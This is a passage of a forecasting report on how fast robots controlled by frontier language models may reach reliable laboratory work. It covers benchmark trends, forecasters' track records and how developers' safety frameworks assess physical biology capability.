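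Humanoid robot prices already overlap with those of ordinary laboratory equipment. Rivière and Denain list humanoids from $13,500 for a Unitree G1 to $130,000 for a Figure robot, compared with $40,000 to $100,000 for a liquid handler. The purchase price doesn't cover the time staff spend setting up the robot and dealing with its failures, which at first could easily cost more than the robot.

There is little evidence about maintenance. Sunday reported no mechanical failures during its home trial, but the trial covered only 121 jobs in 20 homes, or about six per home. A robot working 20 hours a day in a laboratory would get far more wear within a week. It would also have to withstand cleaning fluids, and a failure during a run could cost more in lost samples than in repairs.

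Laboratories then need time to adopt the equipment. Many have to wait for a grant or the next annual budget. A careful laboratory would first run the robot alongside its technicians and compare their results. Laboratories that test patients' samples or make medicines also have to document that new equipment works as intended before they rely on it. These steps could add between a few months and a couple of years. Adoption could be faster the second time, because a laboratory that already owned suitable arms could skip much of this and install the new software.

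### Why "good enough" has more than one date

Different users need different levels of reliability. Rivière and Denain think that a household robot could attract many buyers at around $20,000 if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability, but that warehouse picking requires over 99%. The warehouse standard is higher because a warehouse has to pay someone to deal with every failure, while a family can refold a shirt themselves.

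The same is true of laboratories. A company that tests samples for customers might need to complete 95% of its runs, which allows one failure in about 800 actions without recovery, or one in about 160 with it. It also has to know that its results are right, so hidden errors are especially serious.

Someone who needs only one success can accept a much less reliable robot. If each action succeeds 95% of the time and the robot can't recover from errors, each run has a 12% chance of success. Ten runs would have a 73% chance of producing at least one success, and twenty would have a 93% chance. This works only if the user can afford the materials and tell which run succeeded, and if the robot's failures vary from run to run. Repeating the run won't help if the robot can't do one of the steps at all.

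Without recovery, the demanding laboratory needs a failure rate about 40 times lower than the tolerant user does. If robots' failure rates halved every year, the laboratory would wait more than five years longer than the tolerant user. If they halved every three months, it would wait about 16 months longer. The tolerant user could start even sooner by standing next to the robot and helping when it got stuck.

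Someone trying to cause harm could be a tolerant user of this kind, because they would have no customers to satisfy and would not need the robot to work alone. General-purpose robots could therefore become useful for misuse while commercial laboratories still reject them as unreliable.

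## What do the trend lines imply if they continue?

If the pace of autumn 2026 continued, robots' failure rates on tasks like those in today's tests would fall about tenfold every four to six months. At the pace of the year before, the same improvement would take two and a half to four and a half years. The faster trend is based on only three months of data, and nobody has measured a comparable trend for whole laboratory protocols.

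### How to build a trend

A forecaster picks a measure of performance, combines the results of many tests into one number per model, fits a curve to those numbers over time, and extends the curve. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a compact example in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. Most of them work at Robocurve, the company that tested Astra with a block and a puzzle piece.

The team tested nine language models, some at several settings, on six RoboDojo tasks performed by a real two-armed robot. Scores included credit for partial progress. In one task, the robot had to put three objects in a safe and close the lid, and each of these four steps earned 25%. The team averaged 120 attempts for each setting.

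It then kept only those that beat everything released before them and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their scores. A straight line on that scale means a constant growth rate. The score doubled every 53.9 days from July to October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days.

Extending the trend line almost immediately gives impossible scores. The best models scored 45% to 48%, so one more doubling would take the top score to about 96%, and it would pass 100% a few days later.

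### Why odds work better than percentages

A success rate has to flatten as it approaches 100%, even if the robot is still improving quickly. Odds of success have no such ceiling. They equal *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate:

| Success rate | Failures | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 |

Raising a robot's success rate per action from 90% to 99% multiplies its odds of success by 11, and each further nine multiplies them by about 10. The step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it determines whether the robot can finish a protocol with dozens of actions.

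If the odds of success grow at a steady rate, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses such a model for AI systems. It notes that designers of human exams use the same model, and that Epoch AI and others have found S-shaped trends on benchmarks.

The odds of success can still stop rising when some failures have nothing to do with the model's skill. If the gripper is the wrong shape for 2% of the objects, the odds can't exceed 49 to 1. Something like this happened when Robocurve tested models on standing up two bottles. The bottles lay near the limit of the arms' reach, and the software restricted how far the grippers could tilt. At their best settings, the nine models stood up one bottle in only 6 of 180 attempts, and never both.

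### The Robot Intelligence Index

The broadest attempt to measure a trend is the Robot Intelligence Index from Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations. It gives each policy a rating, much like a chess player's. A lead of *d* points means odds of 10^(*d*/400) to one of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

Robot benchmarks differ widely in their tasks and scoring. Ratings help because they require only knowing which of two policies did better on the same test. But researchers have to keep a test in use long enough to run new policies on it. According to It Can Think!'s *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that researchers keep updating.

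Playground uses π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, as its reference point. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had odds of about 104 to 1 of outscoring it. The speed of the rise depends on the period:

| Period | Growth in the leader's odds | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4 times | About 41 weeks |
| Two years to November 2026 | Fitted trend | About 5 months |
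| Last three months | More than 9 times | About 5 weeks, from a trend fitted since September |

The 21-fold rise on precision tasks, which followed a flat year, also appears to be a rise in the odds of beating rivals, so it doesn't mean that robots failed 21 times less often.

Playground also reports an absolute measure, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks tracked since January 2025. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months, so progress on actual tasks sped up too.

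### How long each extra nine would take

Suppose for now that a robot's odds of success grew as fast as the index. A tenfold gain requires 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That would take about 2.6 years if each doubling took 41 weeks, or about four months if each took five weeks.

The table applies all three rates to improvements that would matter in a laboratory. To complete 95% of 41-action protocols, a robot could fail at no more than one action in 160 with error recovery, or one in 800 without it. The last two rows end at these failure rates.

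| Improvement in success per action | Odds multiply by | At 5 weeks | At 5 months | At 41 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | 11 | 4 months | 17 months | 2.7 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 10 | 4 months | 17 months | 2.6 years |
| 95% to one failure in 160 | 8 | 3.5 months | 15 months | 2.4 years |
| 95% to one failure in 800 | 42 | 6 months | 27 months | 4.3 years |

The results depend heavily on how long the fast phase lasts. If it continued for another three months and progress then returned to the two-year rate, the 42-fold improvement in the last row would take about 17 months.

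### Beating a rival is different from succeeding

The calculation above treats the odds that one policy outscores another, which the index measures, as if they were the odds that the policy succeeds at a task. A policy can outscore another while failing at most of its work. If one policy reliably succeeds in 12% of attempts and another in 8%, the first will nearly always score higher, although it fails 88% of the time.

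π0 is also a low reference point. On NVIDIA's leaderboard of simulated tasks, it succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts in one category, 16 of 840 in another and 1 of 220 in the third. A policy could be almost certain to outperform it and still be of little use.

Playground's projection implies that the odds of success on tasks grow more slowly than the index odds. Another year of doubling every five weeks would multiply the index odds by about 1,350. Yet Playground projects that the leading language model's success rate on the hardest tasks in a real-robot version of RoboDojo would rise from about one in ten to nine in ten, which multiplies the odds of success by 81, from 1/9 to 9. Each doubling of the index odds therefore produces about 0.6 of a doubling in the odds of success.

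Ember-0's results with real robot arms support roughly the same conversion. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rating rose by 317 points, which multiplies the odds of beating a rival by 6.2. The success rate on Ember-0 rose from 19.6% to 41.2%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. Each doubling of the odds on the index therefore corresponds to about 0.6 of a doubling of the odds of success on Ember-0.

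With this correction, the odds of success would increase tenfold in about six months at the fast rate and in almost four and a half years at the slow one. The conversion comes from one pair of models and some rounded projections, so it may not hold for other tasks or at higher success rates.

Average success rates can also hide tasks that a robot never completes, and a protocol that includes one of those tasks will fail every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern in software. On tasks near the limit of a GPT-5 agent's ability, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. When Artificial Analysis had GPT-6.2 Astra control a simulated humanoid, it succeeded at the toy piano task every time but never managed to load the laundry.

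### Can the five-week pace last?

Two models released just over a week apart, Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra, account for about three quarters of the three-month rise in the top rating. Before them, four systems shared the lead, with odds of around 20 to 1 of beating π0. The two releases raised the top rating by 281 points, which multiplied those odds by five. Playground published its analysis six days after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, when the curve was at its steepest. If no other model takes the lead before the end of January 2027, the average doubling time of the odds since late August will lengthen from about four weeks to about seven.

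Robocurve's data, which end before those two models appeared, partly confirm the acceleration. On the fitted line, the score's last doubling, from about 24% to 48%, took 54 days. If the score were a success rate, the odds of success would have nearly tripled in that time, doubling about every five weeks. The score includes partial credit, so this rate's close match with Playground's figure is partly luck. Still, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly outperformed the other four, so the progress was not confined to one company.

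Robocurve's results look more like a step than a steady climb. Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points. Leet and colleagues repeatedly resampled their trials to test the trend, and in 55% of the samples, no model released after 22 September set a record. Dropping one record-setting model at a time gave doubling times between 44 and 61 days, but that check can't show whether the trend will last beyond the autumn.

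Playground and Robocurve also aren't fully independent of each other, because both use RoboDojo tasks. Both have a commercial interest in robot testing. Robocurve's profile on Y Combinator's website says that whoever builds the trusted measure of robot ability "becomes the reference everyone relies on". GPT-6 Astra graded all of Robocurve's recordings, including its own, which could have biased the grades.

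A specialised policy still led at general handling in the RoboColiseum results that 新智元 reported in October, which is evidence against the view that general models lead everywhere. But the results are from a single point in time, so they can't show that a growth rate is wrong.

#### A one-time jump or a new rate?

The autumn gains may have come from a change in the kind of system that leads the index. In August, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) observed that robotics companies were mostly scaling up their own models on their own data and had only weak ties to progress in frontier AI. If so, robots could gain several years of progress at once when a frontier model started controlling them.

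The index fits this account because dedicated robot models are still improving at the slower two-year rate, while language models produced most of the jump. But robots can switch to frontier models only once. After that, they would improve as fast as those models get better at controlling robots.

Playground suggests that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robot use. Across 21 language models, those that were better at coding were generally better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher at robot control than its coding scores would predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher. Differences in general intelligence scores explained little of these extra gains. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed close to the predicted level, so the gains aren't a general feature of new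 models.

If specialised training is the cause, the easiest gains may have come in the first round. That round could also be the start of a much larger investment. The public results don't show which is right, or even whether such training took place.

#### Saturated tests and slow robots

The index will become harder to interpret as more of its benchmarks saturate, because the trend could flatten while robots are still becoming more reliable. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because it takes so long to get a good signal once models do fairly well.

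The opposite error is also possible. If new benchmarks are harder and a few models happen to suit them, a small absolute improvement can produce a large lead.

Speed and cost are improving, but from a poor start. Over Robocurve's test period, the best rate of completing subtasks rose 4.4-fold and the lowest model cost per subtask fell 6.2-fold. Playground projects that in a year, at the fast pace, a success on the hardest RoboDojo tasks would take about 3 minutes and cost $12, down from 30 minutes and $115. All of that saving comes from failing less often, because a single attempt already takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50, and today's model needs ten attempts per success. Getting below 3 minutes would require a faster model or robot, which the projection doesn't assume.

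Robocurve allowed only 40 actions per attempt, so its scores depend partly on efficiency. The weaker GPT models closed the gripper on nothing in 59% to 64% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models. Leet and colleagues think allowing more actions would almost certainly help every model finish more tasks. For a laboratory that can wait, current models may therefore be somewhat more capable than the scores suggest.

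### What METR's time horizons add

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In July 2025, METR compared this measure across several fields:

| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
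| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured separately | About 20 months |

No field showed a clear slowdown. Computer use started far behind other fields but improved at a similar rate, which is encouraging for robotics. METR had few other fields with short horizons, though, so it couldn't tell whether lagging fields usually catch up.

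Driving is the closest of the three to physical laboratory work, and it improved most slowly. For driving, METR could use the distance or time between failures, which resembles the length of unattended work that matters in a laboratory. PhAIL, a test of picking items with a real arm, provides one such measurement for robots. In spring 2026, its best model worked at about 5% of a person's speed and needed help about every four minutes. To work an eight-hour shift without help, it would have to go 120 times longer between interventions, or almost seven doublings. That would take 11 to 12 years at the self-driving rate, three years at a doubling every five months, and eight months at a doubling every five weeks. Nobody knows which rate applies, because a trend can't be estimated from a single measurement.

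A METR summary quoted in *jolting hypothesis confirmed* (2025) includes a simulated robot benchmark, RLBench, among nine tests with a median doubling time of about four months. But METR still wanted to collect detailed RLBench results to check whether longer tasks are harder for robots. They may not be, since a robot that can carry boxes for an hour could fail to seal a tip onto a pipette, which takes a person a second. METR found a similar problem with video, where the length of a clip had little relation to how hard the questions were, and concluded that time horizons may not suit that field.

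The choice of tasks can also change a trend. When METR expanded its software tests from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or corrected some old ones, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two estimates used different but overlapping sets of models. The robot trend covers a much shorter period, so a few new benchmarks could easily change it more.

METR doesn't report horizons at 99% reliability, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which are similar to each other. Trends for robots might also be similar across reliability levels, but robot developers have even less data at 99% and above.

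### What training compute adds

On Epoch AI's trend line, the computing power used to train models for handling objects grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to mid-2025, doubling every five to six months. The largest of these models still typically used only about 1% as much as frontier models in other fields. Epoch AI concludes that computing power doesn't seem to be holding robots back.

Compute trends are useful for judging how much room there is to scale up. A hundredfold increase in compute would take about three years at the historical rate, but a company with enough money could make most of that increase at once, because frontier developers already train at that scale. Using a frontier model to control the robot provides part of that increase without a new training run, which is another reason to suspect that the autumn jump was partly a one-time gain.

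Training compute is a poor guide to what a robot can do. Epoch AI lists the same amount for π0 and π0.5, although π0.5, the later model, could clean unfamiliar homes. Google's SayCan system from 2022 used about four times as much compute as NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 from 2025. Nearly all of SayCan's compute went to training a language model that could only choose from a list of movements.

### Which milestones have a trend?

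Only the first milestone, dependable work on one task in a familiar laboratory, has a trend that a forecaster can use. Success rates on short tasks are rising on several benchmarks, and some are already high. The programs in ACE-CaP-0, for example, succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or odds of about 12 to 1. These benchmarks mostly involve household objects and toys, and laboratory results lag behind them by one to two years, so a forecaster has to add that delay. The trend is also of little use for forecasting sterile work or work with measured quantities, because there are hardly any results to compare.

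Milestone 2, the same work in an unfamiliar laboratory, has no usable trend. Figure's tests in 30 homes and *WetRobo*'s in two laboratories used different robots and tasks, so their results don't form a trend. Some of the benchmarks in Playground's index may vary the scene, but we can't tell how much of a rise in the overall rating came from better transfer.

Milestone 3, completing a whole protocol without help, has not been measured even once on a real robot. The table of extra nines gives a rough substitute, but only if success on single actions carries over to long sequences, the robot notices most of its mistakes, and it can perform every action in the protocol. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the milestone could take years longer, and current trends wouldn't show that delay.

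Trend data exist for some parts of Milestone 4, affordable robots in many laboratories. Model fees are falling quickly and manufacturers are making more robots. Set-up, supervision and repair will probably make up much of the cost at first, but no one has published figures over time for any of them.

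## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when robots will match people's physical skills, and most of the forecasts below that give a date were made before the sudden progress of autumn 2026. Their record is mixed. They have underestimated AI at mathematics and coding, overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory, and made both kinds of error about robots.

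### Forecasts made before September 2026

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into one forecast. In December 2024, users answering its question *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* gave a machine an even chance of matching a kindergartner at building with LEGO by September 2026. Ten months later, the date had moved to March 2027. For each date in the table, users thought the event was as likely to happen before it as after it.

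| Event | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| A machine matches a kindergartner at building with LEGO | March 2027 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| US consumers can get Tesla's humanoid robot | May 2029 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| A general-purpose robotic manipulator costs under $1,000 | December 2031 | Metaculus, December 2024 |
| A developer produces a reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | Metaculus, October 2025 |
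| A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video sells for under $20,000 before 2030 | 45% | Metaculus, October 2025 |
| The same robot at the same price before 2030 | 74% | Metaculus, July 2026 |

The rise in the forecast from 45% to 74% is weak evidence about robots' skill. Users cited falling prices as well as progress in learning from video, and a cheap robot could meet the description even if it failed at most of the tasks it had watched.

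The household robot is closer to what a laboratory needs, and forecasters are much less sure about it. Metaculus users gave it a 25% chance of arriving by April 2029 and a 25% chance of arriving after June 2038. This implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030. Users of the betting site Manifold put the chance before 2030 at 67% in January 2025 and at 49% that December (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). The two sites have different users and different rules for deciding the answer, so similar questions can produce quite different forecasts.

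Company leaders have made bolder predictions. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January 2026 that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability within the year. In the same month, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun said that no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's robot could go on public sale by the end of 2027, well before the Metaculus date.

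Surveys of AI experts often leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical tasks, so 2050 is not a forecast for robots.

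### Forecasts made since September

In October 2026, the head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for robots within one to two years, powered by OpenAI's future GPT-7, according to TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'*. He has a commercial interest in the prediction because his company sells robots. By "ChatGPT moment" he could mean anything from a popular product to a scientific breakthrough, and some people would say GPT-6 Astra already provided one.

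The platform forecasts above don't account for Astra, which came out in September. The platforms' users may well have moved some dates forward since then, so the table may not reflect their current estimates.

### When could AI do without people?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview published by June 2026, is about a much more demanding event, the arrival of "self-sufficient" AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, use the term for AI systems that could keep increasing their own numbers with no human labour. Such systems would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories, and repair whatever broke.

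Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that within ten years robots will handle laboratory work as well as people do. Lee thinks 20 years is the earliest plausible timeline, and puts the chance that it happens by then below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Physical work explains most of this difference. Lee thinks AI systems could direct a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace its manual workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces. He believes the AI systems would need tens of millions of these workers, because jobs such as mining and repairing cables are spread all over the world.

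Dexterity is only part of what Lee means by physical work. He doubts today's robot hands come close to human ones, but he says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. He is at least as worried about robots wearing out within days, and he expects going from a working prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years.

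Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. The autumn results support this view, because a new language model doubled the success rate on the Ember-0 tasks in two months. The experiments with touch sensors support Lee's view that hardware matters too.

Lee also points out that chip factories depend on tacit knowledge that no textbook contains. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that more intelligent systems will work it out by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines and bypass ordinary robots.

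Lee's dates don't apply to laboratories, because a laboratory needs one or two robots, not 100 million, and can call a technician when a motor fails. His concerns about cost and repair matter mainly for milestone 4, affordable robots in many laboratories. But he also expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. A laboratory in that position wouldn't have reached milestone 3, in which a robot completes a whole protocol without help.

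### Scoring an optimist and a sceptic

Early in 2026, Rintamaki wrote in *The One Nine Thesis* that by the end of the year robots could handle objects at human speed with at least 90% "general-purpose reliability" in the real world. He expected developers to combine many sources of improvement, including simulation, first-person video and more computation while the robot works. He thought they could increase some of these more than a hundredfold within the year.

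With less than four weeks left, he is very likely to be wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0 and Figure's robots managed 56% in unfamiliar homes, both far below 90%. GR00T 2 passed 90% on new tasks, but only after demonstrations. Speed is a bigger problem. Most of the robots that Rivière and Denain reviewed in February were several times slower than people, and language models that control robots directly are often slower still.

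Rintamaki may not be wrong by much. Raising the success rate from 41% to 90% would multiply the odds of success by about 13, which would take around seven months at the autumn pace but about five years at the pace of the year before. He also warned that the available tests were primitive, and he wrote "could", so he can fairly say he described a possibility.

Rodney Brooks, the sceptic whose argument about touch appeared earlier, is a useful comparison because he has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them himself. In 2018 he predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. In mid-2026 he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet demonstrated one.

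That prediction was correct. Figure's home trials came in September 2026, after Brooks's earliest date, and tidying living rooms in 30 rented homes falls short of coping with almost any home.

Brooks's format makes it easy to be right, however, because a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. It counts as correct even if the event comes 50 years later. In the same post, he declared two of his predictions correct 18 months early. They were that no company would deploy robots before 2028 to help elderly people with several physical tasks, or to carry parcels from a van into a house. He is probably right, but he made that judgement before the autumn results.

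His forecast for dexterous hands is better because it gives both an earliest and a latest date. He expects them to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hopes for 2040 at the latest. By contrast, Brooks predicts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that robots' usable dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, which no test could settle to everyone's satisfaction.

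Other sceptics have done worse. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* looks back at a prediction that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The doubt about customers may still prove correct, but investment was a poor test of it, because investors can keep funding a company long before its product sells.

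### How well did forecasters predict the Active Site trial?

The most informative forecasts about laboratory work concern people rather than robots. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, they predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI.

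| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Overall, forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, but only four did.

The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual share, and expected AI to add only ten percentage points. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

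Superforecasters came closest, but this is one result from small groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Low guesses also happened to do well in this trial, so a group that usually expects little change could look skilful even if it wasn't.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more.

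Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that evidence builds consensus. That is plausible, but people who see each other's answers may also converge without becoming more accurate.

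The institute then asked the forecasters how a different result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded at the core tasks, it would rise to 1.3%. A tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, would raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, which suggests that forecasters see laboratory skill as one of several barriers.

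After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These rates would be hard to distinguish with one repeat of the same size, because a true rate of 7% could by chance produce a result anywhere from about 3% to 13%. Both forecasts are for novices doing all the work by hand, so they leave out any help from robots.

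### Which way do forecasters err?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's intellectual abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

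The superforecasters predicted the Active Site trial more accurately than any other group, but they were among the least accurate on AI's recent progress. Both results could be explained if they tend to expect slow change.

Forecasts about robots have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Huang and Rintamaki were too optimistic about 2026. Benjie Holson underestimated how quickly robots would complete the household challenges he set in September 2025. He told Scientific American that he thought the most difficult might take a year or a year and a half, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months.

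In most of these cases, people were too pessimistic about when AI would pass a well-defined test, or too optimistic about how soon that would change what happens in ordinary use. Holson's challenges and the mathematics problems were defined tests, while human-speed reliability in the real world and novices' success in a laboratory depend on much more. Lee describes being too optimistic himself. Six years before the interview, he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere, but they still aren't.

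If the pattern holds for laboratories, forecasts for milestone 1 (one dependable task in a familiar laboratory) are more likely to be too late, and those for milestones 3 and 4 are more likely to be too early. Too few forecasts about robots have been scored to rely on this heavily.

### Writing a question that can be scored

When a forecast describes a vague event, people who disagree about whether it happened can both claim to have been right. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes Figure's latest system as letting humanoids apply learned skills in unfamiliar homes. Someone who had predicted this could count it as a success, while a sceptic could point out that the robots failed in 44% of trials. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* predicted that 2026 would be the year of the remotely operated home robot. The start-up Sunday has since reported that its laundry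 robot worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, but the prediction is too vague for anyone to say whether this makes it false.

Even careful surveys can be misreported. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forecasting panel was asked what share of its members would later describe AI progress as "rapid", and a report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 25% of the panel to call it rapid, and the report would have presented that answer as a 25% chance of rapid progress.

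A good question about laboratory robots specifies the task, the number of attempts, the help allowed and the person who decides the result. These examples use harmless tasks, and an independent organiser would run the tests. Forecasters would give separate probabilities for the end of 2027, 2029 and 2031.

1. **One task in a familiar laboratory:** Will a robot unscrew and replace the cap of a standard reagent bottle in at least 990 of 1,000 attempts, and come within one percentage point of trained technicians on the same test?
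2. **The same task in unfamiliar laboratories:** Will a robot meet that standard in each of five laboratories that the organiser chooses after the developer has handed over the robot? It gets one working day to adjust to each, with no new demonstrations and no engineer on site.
3. **A whole protocol:** Will a robot dilute a food dye correctly in at least 95 of 100 runs, from closed bottles to a finished plate, without anyone touching or steering it? Every concentration must be within 5% of its target, and the robot may present a wrong result as correct no more than once.
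4. **Affordable robots in many laboratories:** Will at least 100 laboratories be using a robot that has passed the third test, at a first-year cost of no more than $100,000 each, including set-up, supervision and maintenance? Some laboratories already pay that much for a liquid handler.

The organiser also has to decide how to resolve the question if nobody runs a test. If it resolves as "no", forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will pay for the test. It is better to ask separately how likely the test is to take place and how likely a robot is to pass if the test takes place. Asking for the expected success rate each year would also help, because forecasters could learn from their mistakes long before any robot passed.

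## How should capability assessments plan for the change?

Developers should link their safeguards to staged warning signs from physical tests, and set those signs early enough to allow for fast progress. They now measure laboratory skill mostly with written questions. OpenAI lists a model that can run laboratory equipment by itself among its most serious biological risks, but none of the biology tests it reported for GPT-6 Astra used a robot or an automated laboratory.

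### How current frameworks treat physical work

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which define levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. They also publish system cards, which give the safety results for a particular model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology. A model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if someone can connect it "to tools and equipment" and have it make a regulated or new threat with no human intervention. OpenAI uses the same wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union.

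OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats Astra as High. It suggests that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a wet lab, especially the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting involved. OpenAI tests for this with four sets of written questions, each with a threshold based on experts' scores. The last column counts Astra's refusals as correct, because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

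| Questions about | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

These questions test whether a model knows what a skilled person would do, but not whether a novice could follow its advice or a robot could do the work instead.

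To test whether Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI gave it four prediction tasks on a computer, such as estimating how mutations change a protein's function. Astra missed the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. But the definition of Critical has two conditions, and these tasks mainly test the first. A model could be poor at designing something new and still be able to run the equipment to make something already known.

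OpenAI's conclusion is very probably right for now, since no robot in the published tests has completed a whole biology protocol. But it depends on physical work being difficult, which OpenAI didn't measure. The card came out on 3 September, and people didn't discover how well Astra could control robot arms until after its release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Neither definition mentions robots. Anthropic does name robotics as a field in which automated research could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only the automation of AI research.

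Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. *Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic system card from the same summer, reaches the same verdict on Mythos 5 but calls the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The higher threshold concerns scarce expertise, so judging that a model falls short of it relies less on the difficulty of manual work.

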